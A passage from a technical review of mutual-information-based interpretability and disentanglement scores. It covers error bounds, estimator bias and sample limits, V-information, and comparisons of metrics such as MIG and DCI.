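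MechLight, the researchers' own method, gave the best result with two passages. It displays the attention of one attention head, chosen according to which source the answer came from, so some of the information in its scores may come from that choice and not from the highlights. The calculation also uses only the five numbers, without the words they belong to, so a person who sees the highlighted text might learn more.

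### A higher value with a worse explanation

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes mutual information with the output as a measure of an explanation's fidelity, or correctness. It also shows that this value does not necessarily reflect how inaccurate an explanation is.

Their model was a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a sample of the Avila Bible, a 12th-century manuscript. It uses ten measurements, such as the distance between columns and the size of the margins. A decision tree's rules are easy to read, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the rules the tree actually used. The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input and ranks the measurements by their influence.

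They gave LIME three versions of the measurements: unchanged, with three randomly chosen measurements replaced by a meaningless value, and with every measurement sorted into a few ranges. The table shows averages over 50 runs, and the last column describes the explanation of one sample that the tree attributed to copyist 7.

| Measurements | Information about the original measurements | Information about the tree's output | LIME's own fit (R²) | Explanation compared with the tree's rules |
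|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 | Right measurements ranked at the top |
| Three replaced at random | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | Incorrect, with evidence for and against confused |
| Sorted into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 | Closer to the rules than the random version |

The random version has the highest mutual information with the output but the worst explanation. The replaced measurements include the distance between columns, which the tree needs to recognize copyist 7. Sorting values into ranges gives the lowest mutual information but a better explanation. LIME's own measure of fit is just as misleading.

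Estimation error is part of the explanation. Replacing measurements at random can't add information about the output, so without this error the random version would score no higher than the unchanged one. But it could still rank above the version with ranges.

The other reasons would remain even with perfect estimates. The mutual information is an average over all samples, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe the sample they explained as an exception. The mutual information also measures the information in the measurements LIME receives, not in the ranking it produces, so LIME could reverse the ranking without changing the score.

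This example covers only one tree and one explained sample, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But it is enough to rule out a guarantee that a higher value means a more accurate explanation.

### What an exactly known score proves

A high score limits how often a reader will mispredict the output. If the mutual information is known exactly, the remaining uncertainty, H(Y | E), gives both an upper and a lower bound on the error rate of a reader who always guesses the most likely output given the explanation.

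The upper limit comes from Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. They proved that the error is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits:

error ≤ ½ H(Y | E).

Suppose the output is yes or no, and a particular explanation leaves a probability p of "yes". The best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The remaining uncertainty is h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Half of this entropy equals the error probability when p is 0, ½ or 1, and is larger in between. Averaging over all explanations gives the bound that the error rate is at most half the average remaining entropy. For more than two outputs, Hellman and Raviv merge two of them into one, apply the bound to the shorter list, and then apply the yes-or-no version to the choice between the two merged outputs.

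The lower limit is Fano's inequality. If there are M possible outputs and the reader's error is e, then

H(Y | E) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1).

The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the reader's uncertainty into two parts. The first is whether the guess is wrong, which adds at most h(e) bits. If the guess is wrong, the second is which of the other M − 1 outputs is right, which adds at most log₂(M − 1) bits. With two outputs, the second part is zero.

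For a model that answers "yes" and "no" equally often, the output has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two bounds give these limits:

| Score | Remaining uncertainty | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 11% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 bits | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 bits | 0.0065% | 0.05% |

Both limits are achievable. With a score of 0.99, the error is 0.5% if the explanation determines the output for 99% of inputs and leaves two outputs equally likely for the rest. The error is about 0.09% if every explanation leaves the same small uncertainty. A reader in the first case is wrong more often but knows which predictions are guesses.

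The same calculation applies to the results for highlighted words. If the two sources are equally common and the highlighted words remove 25% of the uncertainty, even the best possible reader is wrong about which passage the model used between 21% and 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Accuracy gives a more direct answer. If one compares the explanation with the model's output, as Feng and colleagues do, and the output is balanced, an accuracy-based completeness of 0.99 means an error of exactly 0.5%. Unlike accuracy, bits also reflect how confident the reader can be in each guess.

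The same score guarantees less when outputs are more varied, because the score is a share of the output's entropy. If a language model's replies have an entropy of 200 bits, a score of 0.99 leaves 2 bits unexplained. Hellman and Raviv's bound on the error is then 100%, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 0.5%, as in the yes-or-no case, would require a score of 0.99995.

Another bound is more useful when a lot of uncertainty remains. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list it alongside Hellman and Raviv's:

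error ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y | E)).

If an explanation leaves H bits of uncertainty about the output, the best guess based on it is wrong with probability at most 1 − 2^(−H). With 2 bits left, that limit is 75%. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* points out that the bound is exact when the explanation leaves all outputs equally likely. For 1,024 equally likely outputs, it gives 1,023/1,024, while Hellman and Raviv's bound gives 5, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. But for a yes-or-no output with a score of 0.99, it gives 0.7%, which is looser than their 0.5%.

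All of these bounds apply to the best possible reader, who knows how likely each output is given each explanation. A real person or a trained predictor may do much worse. The bounds also don't show whether the explanation is true, so they support only the first of the four claims that a high score might seem to certify.

### Rare behavior

The guarantee is about an average over inputs, which rare behavior barely affects. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 1 input in 100, so its output has an entropy of 0.081 bits. A score of 0.9 leaves 0.0081 bits unexplained, which limits the error to 0.4% of inputs. All of those errors could fall on "yes" answers, so the explanation could miss up to 40% of them.

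The problem grows as the behavior becomes rarer. If a model does something once in a million inputs, the uncertainty about whether it will do so on the next input is

10⁻⁶ × log₂(10⁶) + 0.999999 × log₂(1/0.999999) ≈ 0.00002 bits.

Suppose the model's ordinary behavior has an entropy of 10 bits, and an explanation predicts it perfectly but gives no information about when the rare behavior occurs. The score is about 1 − 0.00002/10, or 0.999998. In a service that handles 100 million requests a day, the rare behavior would occur about 100 times a day, and the explanation would predict none of these cases.

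Adding more detail to the rare behavior hardly changes the score. If each rare output contains another 100 bits of detail that the explanation also misses, the average rises by only 0.0001 bits, and the score is still 0.99999.

Guaranteeing that the reader misses at most half of the rare cases requires an error rate of at most 1 in 2 million. Hellman and Raviv's bound guarantees that rate only if the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.000001 bits, which corresponds to a score of 0.9999999.

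A more practical approach is to score the rare behavior separately. If the output variable is whether the behavior occurs, an explanation with no bearing on it scores 0 instead of 0.999998. Yeh and colleagues' method allows something similar, with a completeness score for each class that uses only the inputs in that class. The overall score is the average of these class scores, weighted by how common each class is, so a class that makes up a millionth of the data has almost no influence on it.

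Separate scores only work for behavior that someone has thought to look for and has examples of. A random sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a behavior that occurs on one in a million inputs.

### Changed inputs

The guarantee also covers only the kind of inputs that the researchers sampled. Suppose a reader uses a fixed method to guess the output from the explanation and is wrong on a share e of the sampled inputs. If the model is then used on a different mix in which no input is more than r times as likely as before, the share of wrong guesses is at most r × e. Sason and Verdú give the logarithm of the largest ratio of an input's new probability to its old one as one of the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ.

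The error can grow by the full factor of r. Suppose 1% of the sampled inputs are in French, and the model answers "yes" and "no" equally often in every language. The explanation determines the answer for every other input but gives no information about the answers to the French ones. The score is 0.99 and the error is 0.5%. If the model is used only on French inputs, each of them becomes 100 times as likely, the error rises to 50%, and the score falls to 0.

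People who search for inputs that make a model misbehave are deliberately increasing r. If they find the inputs that cause the one-in-a-million behavior and send nothing else, r is a million. The bound then keeps the error below 1% only if the original error was below 1 in 100 million. Hellman and Raviv's bound could guarantee this only if the explanation left less than 0.00000002 bits of uncertainty.

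For inputs that had no chance of appearing in the sample, r is infinite and there is no bound. Such inputs are easy to make. In a further test on film reviews, Yeh and colleagues added five phrases that matched one of the two critical concepts, such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", to the end of every review. The model's average prediction, where 1 is fully positive, fell from 0.516 to 0.103. They had measured the completeness of 0.97 on ordinary reviews, so it guarantees nothing about how well the four concepts predict the model's output on the altered ones.

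## How accurately can mutual information be estimated?

The error bounds in the previous section require the exact mutual information. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample of inputs, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Many report it in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Binning

The simplest method sorts a unit's values into bins and counts how often each bin occurs together with each value of the concept. The researcher then puts the proportions into the formula

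I = Σ P(i, j) log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where i is a bin and j is a value of the concept. Most public implementations of information-based disentanglement scores work this way, according to Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*.

Chance alone makes this estimate too high on average. Suppose someone tosses two unrelated coins together, twice. One time in four, both coins land on a different side the second time. Each coin then seems to predict the other perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

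For larger samples of N inputs, the estimate for two unrelated variables averages about

(bins − 1) × (concept values − 1) / 2N nats.

With 20 bins, a concept with ten values and 1,000 inputs, this is 19 × 9 / 2,000 = 0.086 nats, or 0.12 bits. With 10,000 inputs it falls to 0.012 bits.

The approximation fails when bins are nearly empty. If the bins are so narrow that each input has its own, any unit seems to determine the concept completely, even if its values are random noise. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that bin width changes the score, but they expect very narrow bins to make a strong relationship look weak. Their published formula instead makes even a weak relationship look strong, because it uses the same inputs to learn the relationship and to test it.

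The problem grows when a researcher searches many units for the one that best encodes a concept. With a yes-or-no concept, 20 bins and 1,000 inputs, the estimate for an unrelated unit averages 0.014 bits, but the largest estimate among 16,384 unrelated units is about 0.04 bits. A search through a sparse autoencoder can therefore turn up a "best unit" even when no unit encodes the concept.

This affects some scores much more than others. MIG subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, which removes most of the error because the two highest estimates among the 16,384 unrelated units typically differ by only about 0.002 bits. InfoC, the compactness score of Hsu and colleagues, divides the highest value by the total for all units. Suppose one unit encodes a balanced yes-or-no concept perfectly and the other 16,383 are active but unrelated to the concept. The true InfoC is 1. With binned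 estimates, the unrelated units add about 225 bits to the total, so InfoC falls to 0.004.

Units in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most inputs, so the formula for the average error doesn't fit them exactly, but the error remains. If a unit is active on only 10 of 1,000 inputs and each of these falls in its own bin, every one of those bins appears to determine whether the concept is present. The estimate is then about 0.01 bits, even if the unit is unrelated to the concept.

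A simple check is to shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the calculation. Shuffling destroys any real relationship, so whatever information remains is error. An estimate found by searching through many units should be compared with the largest value that any unit reaches on shuffled labels.

Binning can also hide a real relationship. Carbonneau and colleagues tested units whose values always rose with a concept but followed an increasingly steep curve. Each unit determined its concept, but most inputs landed in a few middle bins, and the information-based scores fell. Using bins with equal numbers of inputs instead of equal widths would avoid this, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the values.

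Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, repeated the test with two versions of MIG. The version that used nearest neighbors instead of bins stayed stable for longer as the curve got steeper, but it eventually declined too. In this test, the unit and the concept are both continuous and each determines the other exactly, so the true mutual information is infinite and any finite value comes from the estimation method.

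### Neighbors, critics and generative models

Nearest-neighbor estimators avoid bins. The best known is KSG, named after its inventors. For each input, it measures the distance to a nearby input using both variables together, then counts how many inputs lie within that distance on each variable alone. The more closely related the variables are, the more often inputs that are close on one are also close on the other.

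This method works well for a few numbers at a time. With hundreds of numbers per input, nearly all inputs are far from each other, and the distances carry little information about the relationship. The method also performs poorly when two variables are almost identical, because the points lie in a band much narrower than the gaps between neighbors.

Variational estimators train a neural network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The critic T gives each pair a number. MINE, a widely used estimator of this type, calculates

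average of T over real pairs − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

With unlimited data, the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, and the best critic reaches it. With limited data, the average of e^T over shuffled pairs is unreliable because a few rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose the critic's score T is 20 for one shuffled pair in a million and 0 for the rest. The true average of e^T is about 486, and its logarithm is 6.2. A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs will probably contain no such pair, which makes the logarithm 0 and the estimate 6.2 nats too high.

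InfoNCE instead uses a multiple-choice test, in which the critic gets one item and K candidates and has to pick the item's real partner. The estimate is much more stable but cannot exceed log K. With 128 candidates, even a perfect critic gives an estimate of at most 7 bits (4.85 nats), however much information the pairs share. NWJ, a third estimator, has no such cap, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

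*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) compared these estimators on lists of 128 normally distributed numbers, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. All values are in nats.

| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
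| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These results overstate every method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings that brought each final estimate closest to the true value, which nobody can do with a real model.

The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which trains one generative model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The method did well here even when the models assumed the wrong shape of distribution.

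On text, the estimator found 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information is 0, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, which suggests an error of about 2.5 bits near zero.

Diffusion estimators are a newer kind of generative method. They add noise to X and train a network to predict the direction back to the original, with and without access to Y. The more Y helps, the more the two sets of predictions differ, and adding up the squared differences over all noise levels gives the mutual information. The estimate has no built-in cap, but the calculation has to start at a small amount of noise rather than zero, so it misses information in very fine detail.

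### What a sample can prove

A certificate requires a lower bound that the true mutual information almost certainly exceeds, not just a good estimate. McAllester and Stratos proved that such a bound can't be large without assumptions about the data.

Their theorem concerns any method that takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, the number it returns is, with a probability of at least 96%, no larger than

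2 ln N + 5 nats.

The limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, and it holds for every possible method.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 texts and finds that they are all different. Even if they came from a pool of only 100 million equally likely texts, there would be a 99.5% chance of seeing no repeats. The entropy of that pool is 26.6 bits. The true entropy may be much higher, but the researcher can't safely claim that it is, because the sample isn't enough to rule out the pool. Mutual information is never larger than entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

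A related proof shows why estimates that rely on critics are limited. Mutual information depends on how much more common the real pairs are than they would be among shuffled pairs. If 1 in N of the shuffled pairs were replaced with a real one, the measured difference could be at most ln N nats. But a sample of N shuffled pairs would have at least a 1 in 4 chance of containing none of the replacements, and it would then look exactly like a sample from the original shuffled pairs. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality.

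*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the result in terms of sample size, which has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. Even under the looser limit of 2 ln N + 5, proving that the mutual information is at least 100 bits takes more than 90 trillion samples.

This matters for long lists of activations and for texts. In the previous section's example, a language model's replies had an entropy of 200 bits. Even a researcher who knew that figure could prove at most 47 bits of mutual information from a million samples without further assumptions. That would certify a score of at most 0.24, even if the explanation's true score were 0.99.

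The limit hardly matters for a concept with few values, since mutual information with a yes-or-no concept is at most 1 bit. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) shows that for two variables with k values each, the binned estimate needs on the order of k² samples, while the best possible method needs about k²/ln k. In one of the paper's tests, with 200 values per variable, an algorithm needed a little over 5,000 samples to recover which variables were related when it used an improved estimator, and about 25,000 when it used the binned estimate.

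For a yes-or-no output, a researcher can even calculate a certificate. A probe predicts the output from the explanation, and its average loss on new inputs is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error. McAllester and Stratos give a standard inequality for that error:

margin = F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where F is the largest possible loss on one input and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Suppose the output is balanced, the probe never gives either answer a probability below 0.001, and its average loss is 0.01 bits. F is then about 10 bits. At 99% confidence, the margin is 0.16 bits with 10,000 inputs and 0.016 with a million. The certified score is 0.83 in the first case and 0.97 in the second, although the measured score is 0.99 in both.

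Sharper inequalities can narrow the margin when most losses are tiny. Hellman and Raviv's bound on the reader's error requires only an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so it can still guarantee a maximum error when outputs are long texts and nobody can prove how large the mutual information is.

### Testing the estimators against known answers

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) tests seven estimators: two based on nearest neighbors, three variational ones and two versions of the diffusion estimator MINDE.

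Half of the benchmark starts from distributions whose mutual information can be calculated with a formula. The researchers varied the true value from 0 to 10 nats and the number of dimensions from one to three, and averaged over ten runs. They then applied invertible transformations to some of the data. These transformations made every estimator less accurate, even though they leave the true value unchanged, as the first section explained.

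The other half uses real images. In one test, the researchers choose a digit at random and pick two different handwritten images of it. If each image clearly shows its digit, the two images share exactly the information in the label, which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common digits. In another test, the images share information through their brightness. The table shows the errors in nats for four of the estimators.

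| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, same label | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.40 | Too slow | 0.51 |
| Handwritten digits, brightness | 5.0 | Too slow | 2.30 | Too slow | 0.93 |
| Photographs reduced to 16 numbers, same label | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Photographs reduced to 512 numbers, same label | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | Unstable |

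No estimator is the most accurate in every test. KSG, the oldest of these and the one that needs the least compute, is best when images are reduced to 16 numbers, but it can't finish on raw images. MINDE-C, a diffusion estimator, has the smallest error on brightness but fails when images are reduced to 512 numbers. MINDE-J, the other diffusion estimator, was off by 4 to 6.5 nats on the photographs reduced to 16 numbers, and by 4.06 nats even when the true value was 0.

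For photographs, the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the form of the data. The variational estimators failed on the raw pixels but were almost exact once a trained network had reduced each photograph to a short list of numbers. The reduction can't have added any information about the other photograph, so it only made the existing information easier to find.

More data didn't always help. When both variables were single numbers, the average error of InfoNCE with a 64-hidden-unit critic fell from 1.65 nats with 500 samples to 1.09 with 2,000, then barely changed up to 10,000. Diffusion estimators were better at measuring large amounts of information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

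Foresti and colleagues argue that the required sample grows exponentially with the mutual information, not just with the number of dimensions. In their example, X is a random point between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals it falls in. The mutual information is log n, and it takes at least n samples to see every interval once. An estimator that assumes nothing about the data therefore can't report more than log N from N samples. This limit grows half as fast with log N as McAllester and Stratos's, and it rests on an example rather than a proof. The required sample grows exponentially under both limits. Each extra bit multiplies it by 2 under Foresti and colleagues' limit and by about 1.4 under McAllester and Stratos's.

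Assumptions about the data can change this. Foresti and colleagues show that the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows more slowly than the mutual information if the distribution is smooth and the information is spread over many dimensions. On 64-dimensional normal data with a true mutual information of 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats from 100,000 samples, while ln N was 11.5. But the estimate fell to 50 nats when they transformed each variable to be uniformly distributed, which doesn't change the true value. Someone with real activations couldn't tell which of these cases their data resembled.

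Even with a good method, rounding limits accuracy when two variables are almost perfectly correlated. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.501 adds 0.0007 nats, while raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 adds 0.35. Single-precision arithmetic can't reliably distinguish correlations within about one millionth of 1, which limits the estimate to about 6.6 nats.

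The other problem is that rare cases can carry much of the information. Suppose 999 in 1,000 inputs produce the same message and each of the others produces one of a million equally likely messages. Someone who receives the message without errors gets 0.031 bits on average, nearly all of it from the rare inputs. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the estimate is then 0. Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on a channel of this kind and found that they tended to miss the rare part, which made the estimates consistently wrong rather than visibly unstable.

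### Counting only usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed measuring something else: V-information, which Zhu and Rudzicz used to score written explanations. It depends on a chosen family of predictors, V. If f[x](y) is the probability that a predictor f gives to y when its input is x, then

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y) for any f in V,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the input. The family has to include predictors that ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normal errors of fixed size, it reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains.

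V-information has neither of the properties that made mutual information unintuitive. Processing can increase it, for example by decrypting a message. It is also not symmetric, because it can be easy to calculate Y from X but practically impossible to calculate X from Y.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) measures V-information by training two models of the same kind, one with the real inputs and one with empty inputs, and comparing the probabilities they give to the right answers on new examples. The difference in log probability for a single example is its pointwise V-information, which can be negative. These scores can reveal individual failures that an average hides. For example, "Wash you!", from a test of grammar, scored −4.6 bits because the model with real inputs gave the correct label, ungrammatical, about 24 times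 less probability than the model with empty inputs did.

The main gain is measurability. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimate is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

Here B limits the size of the log probabilities, and R measures how easily the family can fit random noise. For typical families, both terms halve when the sample size quadruples, so the required sample size doesn't grow exponentially with the mutual information.

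This doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos, because V-information isn't always a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose a program expands a random 100-bit key into a 1,000-bit text that looks random to every predictor in V. These predictors need 1,000 bits to describe the text, or none if they are given a copy. The V-information between the text and its copy is then 1,000 bits, but the mutual information is only 100. For a concept with few values, V-information is at most the mutual information as long as the predictor family can match how common each value is. A stronger family can then raise V-information but not lower it.

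The drawback is that the score depends on V. In the second two-coin network of the first section, a linear probe extracts 0 bits about coin B, but a small neural network extracts the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a representation can have high total information but low usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

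The same happens with real data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BART-base extracted the most information from the sentences and GPT-2 small the least. Training also affects the estimates. After ten rounds, the models had become less certain of answers they still got right, so the estimates for all four had dropped to their lowest point even though accuracy on new examples had barely declined.

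*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative" and values it for putting many comparisons on a common scale of bits. The comparisons share a scale only if they use the same observer, meaning the same predictive family V. A researcher who can choose V after seeing the results can report anything from 0 to nearly the full mutual information about a concept. *Conditional probing* recommends choosing V for reasons outside the experiment and treating it as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept.

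If the family of predictors V is fixed in advance, a high V-information estimate for a concept with few possible values is solid evidence that a model's activations contain information about it, because any more capable family can extract at least as much. A low estimate shows only that V couldn't extract the information, so it is weak evidence that the activations lack it unless V is at least as capable as whatever might read them.

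*Conditional probing* also extends V-information to ask what a representation adds to something the reader already has, called the baseline. Researchers often answer this by training one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, and subtracting. That can fail badly. If the baseline reveals coin A and the representation reveals coin B, each carries 1 bit about the pair, and the difference is 0. Conditional probing instead gives one probe both sources and the other only the baseline:

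I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Here R is the representation and B is the baseline. For the coins, the representation adds 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

The difference changed a finding about ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its basic word vectors. By simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, a larger model, information about parts of speech from context also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested.

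The same calculation can test output completeness, with the explanation as the baseline and the model's full input as the addition. If adding the input improves the prediction, the explanation omits something. But a result of 0 again depends on the choice of V. In Yeh and colleagues' example about whether the number of heads is odd or even, restoring an omitted toss adds a full bit of information, but a linear probe would measure 0. A later section covers V-information scores for written rationales.

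## Do the scores agree with one another, and with the truth where it is known?

Two scores can rank the same networks differently even when both are calculated exactly, because they can be based on different definitions of a good representation. More data reduces estimation error but doesn't remove this difference. Researchers have compared how the scores rank trained networks, and have scored artificial representations for which they know the right answer.

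### Agreement between scores

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with methods that learn without labels. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Models with higher disentanglement scores also didn't seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

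*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) describes two clusters of scores in these results. MIG and DCI correlated strongly with each other and with SAP, which resembles MIG but uses the accuracy of simple predictions instead of mutual information. The second cluster was BetaVAE and FactorVAE, which both test whether a classifier can tell which concept the researcher held constant. How strongly the scores agreed depended on the data set.

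*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023), which scores six methods on three sets of pictures, gives an idea of how large these differences are. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the methods in the same order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. Calculated from the paper's averages, the rank correlation between MIG and DCI disentanglement is 0.94 for dSprites (flat black-and-white shapes), 0.77 for 3dshapes (colored objects in a room) and 0.99 for MPI3D (objects on a robot arm).

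The two scores give very different values, even for the network they both rank first. On dSprites that network was β-TCVAE, with a MIG of 0.14 and a disentanglement of 0.72. A value means little unless the reader knows what other networks get on the same score.

Scores can also agree across trained networks without measuring the same thing. An example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues has two concepts and three units. One unit carries *a* bits about the first concept only, another carries *a* bits about the second only, and the third carries *b* bits about each. If each concept has an entropy of 1 bit, MIG is |a − b|, while DCI disentanglement, calculated from mutual information, is a/(a + b).

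| Each single-concept unit (a) | Mixed unit, about each concept (b) | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, MIG is high because each concept has one dominant unit, even though the same mixed unit dominates both. In the third row, the units carry little information, which lowers only MIG. The strong correlations in practice suggest that trained networks seldom reach these extremes, at least on simple pictures.

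Carbonneau and colleagues tested the scores on artificial representations for their review and prefer DCI. One advantage of DCI is that it can be computed without bins. In their tests, binning made information-based scores fall when a unit followed a steep curve. But DCI also fails in some simple cases.

### Small examples with a known answer

Another example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues has two concepts and two units. The first unit has an importance of 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second. The second unit has an importance of 0.01 for the first concept and 0.09 for the second, so it contributes little to either, and a tenth of its contribution goes to the wrong concept. The second unit's disentanglement is 0.53, but DCI weights each unit by its total importance, so the first unit counts ten times as much and the overall score is 0.957.

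The example leaves out the step in Eastwood and Williams's method that scales each concept's importances to add up to 1. Including it barely changes the result. The second unit's importance for the second concept is then 1, the unit's disentanglement rises to 0.92, and the overall score is 0.96.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose there are 11 concepts and 11 units, and 80% of each unit's importance is for its own concept and 2% is for each of the other ten. Every unit has a clear main concept, but disentanglement is only 0.60 because the many small shares add a lot of entropy. DCI therefore ranks this representation far below the one with a nearly useless unit.

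Mahon and colleagues give a similar example for MIG. A data set contains equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. The first unit is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and random for the other two. It predicts both color and shape with 75% accuracy, so it carries 0.189 bits about each. The second unit is noise, so the gap is 0.189 for both concepts.

Now suppose the second unit learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, which gives it 0.119 bits of information about shape. The representation is closer to having one unit for color and one for shape, because only the first unit still encodes information it shouldn't. But the gap for shape falls to 0.07, and MIG falls from 0.189 to 0.13.

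Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. MIG is higher when each concept is concentrated in one unit, and by that standard, a second unit that predicts shape makes the representation worse. Sepliarskaia and colleagues use this standard and conclude that MIG always gives high scores to good representations and low scores to bad ones. Mahon and colleagues want different concepts to have different units, which MIG doesn't require.

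The argument defending MIG also applies only to units taken one at a time, so it doesn't cover disguised copies, where two units reveal a concept only in combination. Mahon and colleagues looked for information outside the expected unit by matching each concept with a different unit, then training one small neural network to predict the concept from all the units and another to predict it from all the units except the matched one.

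On 3dshapes, the matched units of β-VAE, a common method, predicted the concepts with about 20% accuracy on their own, after correcting for lucky guesses. All the units together reached 99.8%, and removing the matched unit lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Most of the information was therefore available in other units, although this doesn't show how much of it was in disguised copies. MIG was only 0.06, so it would not have been misleading here.

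Mahon and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy at recognizing new combinations of familiar features, such as a yellow circle after training only on blue circles, blue squares and yellow squares. Across six methods and three data sets, this recognition accuracy correlated at 0.57 with MIG, 0.54 with informativeness, 0.46 with disentanglement and 0.41 with completeness. The correlation was 0.85 for their own score, the accuracy of the matched units.

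This is weak evidence for any of the scores. On two of the data sets, no method did much better than guessing, so most of the useful variation comes from the six methods on 3dshapes. There, the correlation was 0.82 for completeness, 0.80 for MIG and 0.47 for disentanglement. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Four tests that every score fails in part

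In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores systematically. They generated concept values, usually for five concepts and 1,000 inputs, and calculated the units from them with a fixed formula. Because they trained no networks to produce the units, poor training can't explain a bad result.

They were mainly interested in scores that researchers use to show that a network has recovered the true concepts. Of the 62 relevant papers they found, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. MCC pairs each concept with a different unit, choosing the pairs that give the highest average correlation. R² is the share of a concept's variation that a probe can predict from all the units, so it is a form of informativeness.

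They proposed that a good score should have four properties:

- It depends on how the network encodes the concepts, not on whether the concepts are correlated in the data.
- It is 1 if the units capture everything that varies independently, and lower if they miss any of it.
- It doesn't change when a network uses more units to encode the same concepts equally well.
- It is close to 0 for a representation that has nothing to do with the concepts.

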